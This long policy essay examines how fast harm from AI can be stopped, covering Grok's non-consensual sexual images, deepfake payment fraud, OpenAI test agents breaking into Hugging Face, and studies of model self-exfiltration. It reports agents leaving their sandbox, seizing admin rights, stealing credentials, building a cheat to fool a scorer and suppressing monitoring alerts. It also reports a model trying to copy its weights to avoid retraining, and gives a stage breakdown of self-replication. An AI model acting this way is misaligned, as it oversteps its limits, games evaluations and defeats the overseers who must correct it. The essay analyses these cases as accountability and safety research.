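Grok posted all 4.4 million counted images before any authority cut off access to it or a court ordered it to stop. This is partly because the reporters stopped counting on the day X restricted the feature. The daily rate is more informative. On average, Grok posted about 200,000 sexualised images of women a day. Ofcom gave X four days to respond, which is very short by a regulator's standards, but at that rate Grok would have posted about 800,000 more images in that time.

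X first tried to deter its users by warning that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, TechSpot reported. Police have since arrested several people for using Grok to make sexual images of children, in some cases after X reported them, according to Techdirt. Those arrests may deter others, but a thousand convictions, each for a single image, would cover only one in 1,800 of the sexualised images of women. When X put the feature behind a paywall, the number of images fell sharply within a day.

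X's new rule didn't cover Grok's separate app or website, where Conger and colleagues found that users could still make sexual content in private. On X, Grok mostly refused to put women in bikinis but would still put them in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research* reported that 29 of the 101 images of children in CCDH's sample were still online on 15 January.

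### The first court order

Offlimits, a centre that works against online sexual abuse, brought the Dutch case because it thought regulators were moving too slowly (Jahangir, 2026, *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content*). It asked the Amsterdam District Court for an *interim measure*, a temporary binding order that a court can issue before it decides a case. The order came 77 days after the count of images ended. It prohibited Grok from undressing people in the Netherlands without their consent, and X from offering Grok while it could still do so. The penalty for disobeying was €100,000 a day, up to €10 million, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. A company that disobeyed would reach that cap after 100 days, after which this penalty would give it no further reason to comply.

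The Dutch court's order came too late for the women whose pictures Grok had altered in January, but it could prevent further harm. IO+'s *Dutch court bans Grok AI from making non consensual nudes* (2026) reported that lawyers had demonstrated in court that Grok could still undress people. Offlimits (2026) argued that the order in effect applied worldwide, because Grok doesn't check where the person in a photo lives.

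Regulators have taken longer. By law, Ofcom must publish provisional findings and let the company respond before imposing a fine of up to £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In October, Ofcom was still gathering evidence and had not reached provisional findings, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). Ofcom also could not investigate the standalone Grok service for making illegal images, because the British law doesn't cover that, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*.

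The EU's Digital Services Act already required large platforms to assess their own risks every year, which might have caught the problem in advance. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three reports mentioned Grok as a risk, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle doubts that Europe needs new rules more than it needs to enforce existing ones.

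### Removal within 48 hours

The US Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, including deepfakes. Since May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the removal duty. Its first public step was to send warning letters to a dozen websites, which Newsroom America reported on 20 May, a day after the duty took effect. The letters carry no penalty, but they let the websites know that the agency is watching. The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) asks victims to report any platform that misses the deadline.

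The 48 hours start when the victim requests removal, which may be long after the image appeared. Suppose half of an image's remaining views happen every 12 hours, and the victim finds it after a day and complains immediately. If the platform takes the full 48 hours, more than 98 percent of the views will happen before the image comes down. Even if the platform took only three hours, 79 percent would already have happened, because three-quarters came before she found it. Removal helps much more when an image would otherwise stay online for years.

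The platform must delete the copies on its own service, but it can't delete a picture that someone has saved to a phone, sent in a private chat or posted on a foreign website. Search results can also outlast the website. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. For 26 of them, search engines still listed results from sites that had gone offline, for example because authorities had seized the domain.

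### Matching known images and blocking new ones

Platforms can find some copies without waiting for another complaint. *Hash matching* turns an image into a short string of numbers, or hash, that changes little when someone resizes or compresses the picture. PDQ, a method published by Meta, produces a hash of 256 binary digits, and software usually treats two images as a match if 31 or fewer digits differ. A British service called StopNCII creates the hash on the victim's device and sends it to participating platforms, so the victim doesn't have to share the picture. A platform can then block a matching upload before anyone sees it.

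Hash matching works for an image that already exists, but a generator can make a new one from the same photo in seconds. The new image may have a different pose or background, which would give it a completely different hash. Matching could have slowed the spread of a particular Grok image but not the production of millions of new ones.

Blocking at generation prevents the first copy. The software can refuse the request or check the finished picture before releasing it. Mistakes are unavoidable, since the request "change the dress to a swimsuit" might come from a harasser or from a shop editing pictures of its own model, but a false refusal usually harms an honest user much less than a false approval harms a victim. Some failures are much easier to avoid. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters finding that Grok still made sexualised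 images when users explicitly said the people in them had not consented.

Since 2 December 2026, the EU has barred providers from selling an AI system that can make intimate images of people without their consent unless it has adequate safeguards. The maximum penalty is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). On the first day, nine of the ten most popular nudifier sites were still accessible in at least two EU countries. Researchers uploaded an AI-generated picture of a woman to all ten, and Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (2026) reports that eight removed clothing. The only safeguard was a checkbox where users claimed to have consent.

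One day is too short to judge the ban, but it will be harder to enforce against these sites than against X. Many are small, foreign and anonymous, and undressing people is all they do. Shultz and colleagues therefore want duties for the app stores, payment companies and web hosts that nudifiers rely on. These companies are easier to identify, and most have other business to protect.

A badly written ban can also restrict lawful images. Minnesota passed a ban on nudification technology in 2026, and xAI sued in July to block it. Mike Masnick, who condemns both Grok and nudifier apps, argued on Techdirt that the law covers far too much and clearly violates the First Amendment.

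### The video call that cost Arup $25 million

In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message that seemed to come from the chief financial officer in the UK, asking for a secret transaction. The employee suspected a scam, but then joined a video call with deepfakes that looked and sounded like the officer and several colleagues. The employee made 15 transfers to five bank accounts in Hong Kong, totalling HK$200 million (about $25 million), and discovered the fraud only after contacting head office. Hong Kong police said this was about a week after the first message.

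Other victims have got their money back. In February 2025 fraudsters imitated the voice of Italy's defence minister, Guido Crosetto, and asked rich business people to help pay for the release of kidnapped journalists. Massimo Moratti, a former owner of the football club Inter Milan, sent almost €1 million. Italian police traced the money to an account in the Netherlands and froze it. The next month, a finance director in Singapore sent about $499,000 after a deepfake video call, then became suspicious when the callers asked for another $1.4 million. Police in Singapore and Hong Kong recovered the money within days.

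### How a bank recalls a payment

A victim first has to report the fraud to the bank that sent the money, which then asks the receiving bank to return it. The receiving bank freezes whatever is left while it investigates, but it usually can't just send the money back, because the account holder may have a legal claim to it. The return may need the holder's consent or an order from a court or the police. If the money has already moved, the banks have to repeat the process with the next account. Fraudsters use this time to split the money among several accounts, withdraw cash or buy cryptocurrency.

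To see how much an hour can matter, suppose that half of whatever remains of a $1 million payment disappears every 12 hours.

| Time until the freeze | Money still recoverable |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | $944,000 |
| 6 hours | $707,000 |
| 24 hours | $250,000 |
| 72 hours | $16,000 |
| 1 week | $61 |

Thieves move real money in larger steps, and may empty an account within minutes or leave it untouched for days. The general pattern still explains why the FBI's procedure for recalling large international transfers has traditionally applied only within 72 hours of the payment.

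Recalling fraudulent payments can work well, but it is rarely possible. According to the FBI's internet crime report for 2024, the bureau's recovery team tried to stop 3,020 fraudulent transactions worth $848 million and froze $562 million, or 66 percent, down from 71 percent the year before. These were mostly cases reported quickly enough for the team to attempt a recall. People reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI that year, so the frozen money equaled only about 3 percent of the total.

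### Delaying payments and calling back

A bank can gain time by holding a suspicious payment. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to delay a payment by up to 72 extra hours when they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud, but they must cover any interest or charges the customer incurs because of the delay. They also have a financial reason to use this power, because they must refund up to £85,000 to most individuals who are tricked into sending a domestic payment. The sending and receiving banks split the cost of these refunds, which are not available to companies as large as Arup.

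Holding payments also affects honest customers. A hypothetical bank handles a million payments a day, 100 of them fraudulent. Its software catches 80 of the frauds and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the honest payments, so the bank delays about 5,000 honest payments to catch 80 fraudulent ones. If the average fraud is £5,000 and every caught fraud fails, the holds save £400,000. They are worthwhile if the delayed honest customers lose less than £80 each on average. The loss is probably smaller than that when the payment is for a birthday present, but not when a house purchase collapses because the deposit arrives late. Delaying every payment would also catch the other 20 frauds, if the victims realised in time, but it would inconvenience 200 times as many honest customers.

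Call-back checks apply only to large or unusual payments. Before making one, an employee phones the person who asked for it, using a number the company already has. A more convincing deepfake doesn't defeat this check, because the employee doesn't have to judge whether a face or voice is real. If a firm makes 2,000 such payments a year and each check takes ten minutes, it spends about 333 hours, or $20,000 at $60 an hour. The checks would pay for themselves if they lowered the yearly chance of a $25 million loss like Arup's by 0.08 percentage points.

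A private question can also expose an impersonator. In July 2024 a caller imitating Ferrari's chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, asked another executive for help with a confidential deal. The executive asked which book Vigna had recently recommended, and the caller hung up. Call-backs fail when an employee skips them because the boss seems to be in a hurry, or when a fraudster has already changed the phone number in the company's records.

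Neither method helps someone who sees a deepfake of a celebrity praising an investment, since few people can phone the celebrity to check. The European Commission wants Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to act earlier against these scams, for instance by verifying who is behind each advertisement and sharing warning signs with banks. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) describes millions of scam advertisements, which EU users had seen billions of times. The Commission opened the case in April 2024 and announced its preliminary findings on 3 December 2026. Meta can still respond before the Commission decides whether to fine it.

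## AI agents that break into computer systems

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face while taking a cybersecurity test. Grok had altered photos at its users' request, but nobody at OpenAI had told these agents to attack another company. Safety researchers call this a *loss of control*, which means that an AI system acts outside the limits its developer or user has set, and they can't promptly stop it.

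The public record of this cyberattack is unusually detailed. Hugging Face published a timeline on 27 July, and OpenAI published its own on 26 August. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research studied the agents' transcripts at OpenAI's request.

### Warning signs from May

The test, ExploitGym, contains 898 tasks in which a model has to exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran it with some safeguards switched off, to measure the most its models could do. There were 198 tasks that none of its models had solved before, and some of these may be impossible. OpenAI later found that 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other were from this unsolved group.

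The first signs came during training, on 8 May, when an agent that needed files from the internet tried to get out of its closed environment and failed. Four days later another agent left a note in a shared software store, asking other agents for a missing file. More agents found such notes and added their own, turning the store into a message board. On 26 May agents reached the internet through the store without permission. An internal team noticed some of this around the same time.

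On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym gave themselves administrator rights over the store. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and responders traced the activity to the test and the message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

The agents' activity crashed the store late on 4 July. Staff who investigated the next day found that agents had taken it over, so they shut it down. They had a rebuilt version running by early on 6 July, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. According to its report, the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not yet understand how significant the message board was. Agents reached the internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July.

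### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions by the agents, from 02:28 UTC on Thursday 9 July to 14:14 on Monday 13 July. The agents spent the first two days outside the company's systems, setting up a base on another organisation's computer and collecting leaked passwords. They got in on Saturday 11 July, and 44 percent of the actions took place that day, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

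They obtained their first internal Hugging Face credentials at 04:38 that morning and ran their first command on one of its servers at 16:07. Less than 13 hours later they had administrator access to several groups of linked computers. By Monday they had run code on 41 server processes, downloaded four private code repositories, and taken credentials for the company's cloud accounts, internal network and messaging system.

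The agents also opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected with cybersecurity tests. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, warns against treating these as the full extent of the damage. Hugging Face's controls blocked 84 attempts to reach credential and key stores, but the agents opened one file-like object that held 136 keys. The agents could have changed the company's source code, though Hugging Face found no sign that any altered software reached its users.

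Investigators disagree about the agents' goal. OpenAI and Hugging Face say the agents were trying to steal the test's answers. METR and Redwood Research found that the agents already had a way to produce answers without solving the tasks as intended, and were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. Greenblatt (2026), of Redwood Research, wrote that the agents had developed this universal cheat within four hours. If METR and Redwood are right, hiding the answers better might not have prevented the attack. About 1,200 agents exchanged 70,000 messages on the board, and 700 joined the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

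Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. It disclosed the break-in on 16 July, when it still did not know who was responsible, and reported it to law enforcement. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI's agents were still active inside its own research systems. A monitoring tool alerted staff at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and they began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents took control of one of OpenAI's servers and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys.

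On 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials it had found among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them while responding to its own break-in. That was how OpenAI learned that its models were the attackers, according to Willison's account of a talk by OpenAI staff (*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, 2026). OpenAI announced this on 21 July. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model that had done most of the damage.

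OpenAI (2026) also found that its models used leaked passwords to enter four accounts on four other online services during the incident. The models used two of these accounts to support the attack and only read from the other two.

### Forty-four hours of damage

The clock in this table starts at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, when the agents first obtained internal credentials from Hugging Face.

| Measure | What ended it | Time |
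|---|---|---|
| Harm window | Agents copied the private source code | About 44 hours |
| Detection time | Hugging Face noticed, probably on 13 July | About 43 to 58 hours |
| Interruption time | Hugging Face cut off access | About 58 hours |
| Sanction time | No penalty or binding order known by 5 December | At least 147 days |

The first two figures are estimates. The agents continued until Monday afternoon, but they had the credentials, the customer datasets and the code by early that morning. Hugging Face hasn't published the hour it noticed them, but it wrote on the Thursday that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which suggests Monday. Counting from the first recovered action on 9 July would add about 50 hours to each of the first three figures.

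The victim ended the intrusion without help from any authority. OpenAI, which had started the test, received its alert more than eight days after the agents got in.

Hugging Face could have acted sooner, because several of its security tools had detected signs of the attack. Nobody gave the alerts a high enough priority or connected them during the attack. Cutting the agents off when they ran their first command on Saturday would have prevented the last 46 hours of the attack, including the loss of the company's source code. The company has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week.

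OpenAI had an even better opportunity. Its alert of 27 June came two weeks before the break-in, and the outage came a week before. Ending the test at either point would have lost some research time but very probably prevented the attack. OpenAI concedes that it could have responded earlier to some of the early signals.

### Letters, subpoenas and a lawsuit

In August, fifteen state attorneys general, including those of Texas, Florida and Alabama, sent OpenAI a letter with the first official demands. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, they told the company to preserve its records, protect employees who reported wrongdoing, and stop the kind of testing that had led to the breach until it could show that the testing was safe. The letter was not a court order, so OpenAI could keep testing without violating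 one.

Alabama Attorney General Steve Marshall announced a subpoena on 24 August (Alabama Attorney General, 2026). California opened a formal investigation in September and served its own subpoena on 30 September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). At about the same time, a Federal Trade Commission probe of OpenAI and other developers was reportedly likely to escalate (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). California's law on reporting AI incidents had played no part because it covers a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured.

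California sued on 16 November, 128 days after the break-in, under two old and very broad laws. One prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other covers *public nuisances*, which interfere with rights that a whole community shares. States have traditionally used public nuisance laws against problems such as blocked roads and polluted rivers. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment it had reason to distrust.

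California also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The state accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with little more than blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages.

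OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit seemed to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to OpenAI's published reports and strengthened safeguards, and said the company would keep working with the attorney general's office (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No ruling is publicly known as of 5 December.

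Courts may not excuse a lab just because every other lab has the same problem. In 1932 a US appeals court held the owner of two tugboats responsible for lost barges because the tugs had no working radios to receive storm warnings, even though few tugs carried radios. The judge, Learned Hand, reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. That was a negligence case and California's claims rest on different laws, but a court could reason similarly about what counts as unfair.

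Criminal charges look less likely. The security expert Bruce Schneier asked why prosecutors weren't using the federal computer crime law, and in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) he compared the incident to the Morris worm, a program that a student released in 1988 and that spread out of control across the internet. The student said he hadn't meant to do damage, but a jury convicted him. Most offences under that law require knowingly or intentionally entering a computer. The student had deliberately written his program to enter other people's computers, but nobody at OpenAI is known to have intended its agent to do that.

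### What a late ruling could still change at OpenAI

California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. The total penalty depends almost entirely on how a court counts violations. If it counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation per defendant, the total would be $400,000, which is negligible for a company that investors valued at $500 billion in October 2025. If it instead counted each of the 17,600 recorded actions, the total would be $88 million.

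A third way of counting could produce a much larger sum. In a 1973 case about encyclopaedia sellers, California's Supreme Court counted one violation for each person who had received a misleading sales pitch. If a court found that OpenAI had misled a million people about its safety practices and counted the same way, the two defendants could owe up to $5 billion, though judges can choose a lower amount per violation.

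OpenAI could pay any of these sums and can't disappear, so it isn't judgment-proof for harm on this scale. A greater obstacle to deterrence is that it may not get caught. The Hugging Face attack became public because an outside company noticed it and disclosed it. If only the 27 disclosed incidents could lead to a penalty, OpenAI would be punished for about a third of its losses of control, and each penalty would have to be about three times the harm to make up for the incidents that go unpunished.

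A penalty also can't make staff recognise a danger they don't understand. Those on call on 27 June saw the alert but misjudged it, much as Knight Capital's staff ignored 97 emails. The prospect of a large penalty would have to work earlier, by persuading managers to pay for better monitoring or to have certain alerts stop a test automatically.

Binding orders may matter more than the money. A court could require OpenAI to isolate its tests properly, watch them continuously and stop them when an agent gets out. A judge could also issue an interim measure before a full trial. Such orders would be too late for Hugging Face, but the problem seems likely to recur. According to Boone, OpenAI reported in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off.

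Writing a good order is difficult when the company holds most of the evidence. An order that is too strict could also do harm. Developers use these tests to find out what a new model can do before releasing it, so if an order banned them all, customers would discover the next dangerous ability after release.

Repair is the simplest part in principle. Hugging Face could add up what it spent on investigators, rebuilt servers and new credentials, and OpenAI could easily pay that amount. Civil penalties would go to public treasuries, not to Hugging Face. Hugging Face is not publicly known to have sued, and its chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he believed there was "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

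### Spies who used Claude

An earlier case involved malicious intent. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, noticed suspicious activity by some of its users. It spent the next ten days tracing the operation, closing accounts, and warning victims and authorities. Its November report, *Disrupting the First Reported AI-Orchestrated Cyber Espionage Campaign*, attributed the activity with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

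The group had targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90 percent of the work. People chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. They had to supervise Claude because it sometimes exaggerated its findings or reported passwords that didn't work. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical evidence for others to check its account.

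As at Hugging Face, a private company stopped the attack. Anthropic could do so because Claude was running on its computers. Anthropic didn't publish when the first intrusion began, so outsiders can't work out the harm window or the detection time. The response took ten days after detection, which was quick for an investigation of this size but long enough for a spy to copy many files.

More than 14 months later, nobody is publicly known to have been charged over the espionage campaign. The case differs from OpenAI's mostly in who authorities can find. Within a week of disclosure, California officials knew which company was involved and that it was headquartered in San Francisco. Anthropic attributed the espionage to a government's hackers but named no individual whom police could arrest.

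### Patches against attackers

AI can also shorten the time defenders have to fix a flaw. On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70 percent of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had reported the flaws after audits with OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (2026). A fix protects those who install it, but attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw.

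Word of the PHP flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers would use AI to exploit them before fixes were in place. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily restricted access to their websites. By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass attacks, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026).

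So defenders had at least several days. That may be because website owners patched quickly, or because the flaws were harder to use at scale than people feared. The precautions were disruptive either way, since a news site that turns readers away causes some of the same disruption as an attack.

The time between a patch's release and the first attack on the flaw it fixes had already been shrinking for years. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, found that this took an average of 63 days in 2018 and 2019, 32 days in 2021 and 2022, and five days in 2023. A company that installs fixes once a month leaves each flaw open for about 15 days on average. That used to be quick enough, but it is now too slow, at three times the 2023 average for attackers.

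VulnCheck, a company that tracks attacks, found that attackers had exploited about 29 percent of the flaws for which it first saw evidence of exploitation in 2025 on or before the day the flaw became public, up from about 24 percent in 2024. Companies can't patch a flaw they haven't been told about, so they have to rely on noticing the intruder. These figures cover only exploited flaws, which are a small minority of all published flaws.

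Liability is little help here either. Volunteers and a small foundation maintain PHP as free software, and its licence disclaims responsibility for damage. Website owners who ignore a fix for months are easier to blame. The threat of a penalty could make them patch sooner, but expecting them to patch within hours would be unreasonable, because a rushed update can break a working site.

### Hackers beyond the reach of courts

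Prosecutors do charge foreign hackers, but usually long after the attack. The four cases below are American ones.

| Attack | Start | First public charges or arrest | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry, which locked computers around the world | May 2017 | September 2018 | 16 months |
| Theft of personal data from the credit agency Equifax | May 2017 | February 2020 | 33 months |
| Theft of Covid-19 research from US universities | February 2020 | July 2025 | 65 months |
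| Ransomware spread through the software company Kaseya | July 2021 | October 2021 | 3 months |

The North Korean programmer charged over WannaCry and the four Chinese military officers charged over Equifax are not known to have appeared in an American court. The other two cases ended in arrests because the suspects travelled. In Milan, Italian police arrested Xu Zewei, a Chinese citizen accused of stealing the Covid-19 research. Polish police arrested Yaroslav Vasinskyi, a Ukrainian, three months after the Kaseya attack. In May 2024 a US judge sentenced him to more than 13 years in prison and ordered him to pay over $16 million.

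Arrests like these are rare. In 2018 Third Way, an American policy institute, estimated that about 3 in every 1,000 cybercrimes reported to the FBI led to enforcement action. At that rate, a $10 million penalty has an expected cost of $30,000 to the offender, before allowing for delay. The expected cost is lower still for an intelligence officer who never leaves his country and whose government will neither extradite nor fine him. Charges can still keep such people from travelling or working abroad, which may deter some of the private contractors whom governments hire.

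Acting after an attack can do more to disrupt a hidden group than to deter it. In early 2021 hackers planted tools on thousands of servers running Microsoft's email software so they could return later. That April, about six weeks after Microsoft revealed the attacks, the US Justice Department announced that a court had allowed the FBI to delete these tools from hundreds of computers in the United States. The FBI could do this without knowing who had planted the tools, as long as it knew where they were. It removed them more than four years before the arrest of Xu, whom American prosecutors later linked to the same campaign.

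The FBI acted without first telling many of the owners, which is a considerable power to give the police. It also didn't fix the underlying flaw, so attackers could again take over servers that the owners hadn't patched.

Money is sometimes recoverable too. In May 2021 the operator of Colonial Pipeline, a large American fuel pipeline, paid a ransom of 75 bitcoin to criminals who had locked its computers. The Justice Department seized 63.7 bitcoin of the ransom about a month later. Spies don't demand ransoms, so the authorities have no comparable payment to seize from the group that used Claude. The organisations it broke into can change their passwords, but they can't take back the information it read.

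## Models that escape, are stolen or are released for download

OpenAI stopped its agents in July 2026 by ending their tests, and Anthropic stopped the spies who used Claude by closing their accounts. Both companies could do this because the models ran on their own machines, and neither could have stopped a copy of the weights running on someone else's computers.

A model's weights are files that can be copied at almost no cost. Copying leaves the original in place, so its owner may not notice the theft. Every copy is identical and can run wherever there is enough hardware. Qwen3.5-122B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, takes up about 119 gigabytes and fits on a cheap portable drive. Even if a developer found and deleted 999 of 1,000 stray copies, whoever held the last one could replace the rest.

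Copying the model may take only hours, but the harm has no obvious end, because people can go on misusing the model for years and nobody can switch it off for everyone. Late enforcement is still useful. The threat of prison may deter an employee from leaking the files, courts can punish each person who misuses them, and a careless developer may have money to compensate victims.

### Four events that people call an escape

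Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) wrote in *AISN #78*, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, that OpenAI and Anthropic models had escaped internal testing and hacked companies. This doesn't imply that the models themselves got away, because an agent can act across the internet while its model stays on the developer's computers. Neither developer reported losing any weights.

OpenAI's agents left their test environment in May 2026, when they first reached the internet without permission. In July they entered a system at another company, Hugging Face. Leaving a test environment and entering an outside system are separate events, and an agent can do one without the other. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude had compromised real systems during cybersecurity tests without breaking out of its test environment. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported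 that, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner, the environment had internet access although the prompt said it had none. Claude therefore treated real systems as part of the exercise. Fortune (2026) quoted a critic of the phrase "going rogue" who said that Anthropic's agents "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do".

Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts for similar behaviour. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others as serious. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a similar problem when agents in its tests created fake identities and tried to persuade real people to approve malicious code, according to CBS News' *AI models are behaving unexpectedly*.

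*Self-exfiltration* means that an AI system copies its own weights to computers its developer doesn't control. No public report describes a case outside an experiment, and *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) still called a full escape hypothetical in October. But some models have tried it in tests. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. When given the chance, the model tried to copy its weights out in 35 to 80 percent of trials, compared with 0.5 percent in the control condition.

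People have leaked weights several times. In March 2023, a week after Meta began sharing its LLaMA model with selected researchers, somebody posted a link to the weights on the internet forum 4chan. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but the model kept circulating. In January 2024 the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked an older model. No theft of a leading closed model from its developer's own computers has become public, but one could have gone unnoticed, because a thief can copy the weights and leave the original in place.

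| Event | Where the weights end up | Known cases by 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An agent leaves its test environment | With the developer | OpenAI's agents, 2026 |
| An agent enters someone else's system | With the developer | OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents, 2026 |
| A model copies its own weights out | On computers the developer doesn't control | Experiments only |
| A person steals or publishes weights | On computers the developer doesn't control | Several leaks and many lawful releases |

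In the first two rows, the developer can still interrupt the harm by turning off the model, if it notices, but in the other two it can't.

### The stages of self-exfiltration

AISI's *RepliBench*, a 2025 set of tests, divides self-exfiltration and what follows into four abilities: obtaining computing power or the money to pay for it, getting hold of the AI's own weights, setting up a working copy on a new machine, and persisting there while people try to regain control. In one task, a model tried to open a cloud computing account using simulated email and text-message checks. In another, it tried to create copies that could then make further copies across a network.

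The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 percent on 15 of the 20 families of tasks tested, and on nine when AISI used only the hardest version of each task. The score is the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds, so a model that succeeds on only 7 percent of its attempts would score about 52 percent. That's a reasonable way to measure danger if an AI can keep trying, but in a real company each failed attempt might set off an alarm.

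In tests built by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, models were good at renting computers and moving cryptocurrency. They failed completely at an identity check that required a fake selfie and a matching ID, though AISI expected this to become easier as image generators improved. They also struggled to get past realistic protections on model weights and to set up lasting copies of themselves. The researchers concluded that the models of the time posed no credible threat of self-replication but were improving rapidly.

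AISI also warned that a model could succeed at each part separately and still fail to complete the whole process. A model with an independent 50 percent chance of success at each of the four stages would complete all four only about 6 percent of the time.

Air and colleagues, at the research organisation Palisade, tested several stages together by telling each model to break into a server, copy a set of weights onto it and get the copy running. The Claude and GPT models couldn't reach their own weights, so they copied a Qwen model's weights instead.

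| Model | Weights it copied | Working copies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen's | 2 of 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen's | 6 of 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen's | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen's | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen's | 12 of 36 | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 of 48 | 33% |

These rates exclude runs in which a model refused. GPT-5.4 refused 46 times, and its rate falls to 15 percent if those runs count as failures.

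In a longer experiment, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself from a server in Canada to one in the United States, then to Finland and India. Each copy launched the next attack without human help. Making the three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the researchers then ended the experiment.

The models improved strikingly within a year, but the experiment made replication easy. The weights were unprotected on the first machine, each target had one simple flaw and no defences, and the prompt named the flaw. Nobody tried to remove the copies. The study therefore shows that current models can replicate onto a poorly secured server with the right hardware. It provides little evidence about whether they could get weights out of a well-guarded company or keep their copies running afterwards.

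The newest results concern smaller models and cheaper machines. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested whether models could spread across household devices such as smart ovens and Android TV boxes. A model with nine billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) got itself running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, a larger model, completed the whole process, as did stronger models. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) noted that these tests, too, were simplified, with some security steps removed. If small models keep improving at their past rate, Zhou and Freeman expect them to match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026.

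According to Air and colleagues, AISI reported that models' success rate on its replication tests rose from 5 percent to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025, but it saw no model try to replicate spontaneously. Anthropic and OpenAI have meanwhile given replication less weight in their safety policies, which was easier to defend when the best models succeeded 6 percent of the time. Anthropic once required stronger safeguards for any model that could replicate autonomously, but its 2026 policy no longer lists this ability as a reason for them. OpenAI still studies the ability but no longer delays releases because of it.

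### How upload limits buy time

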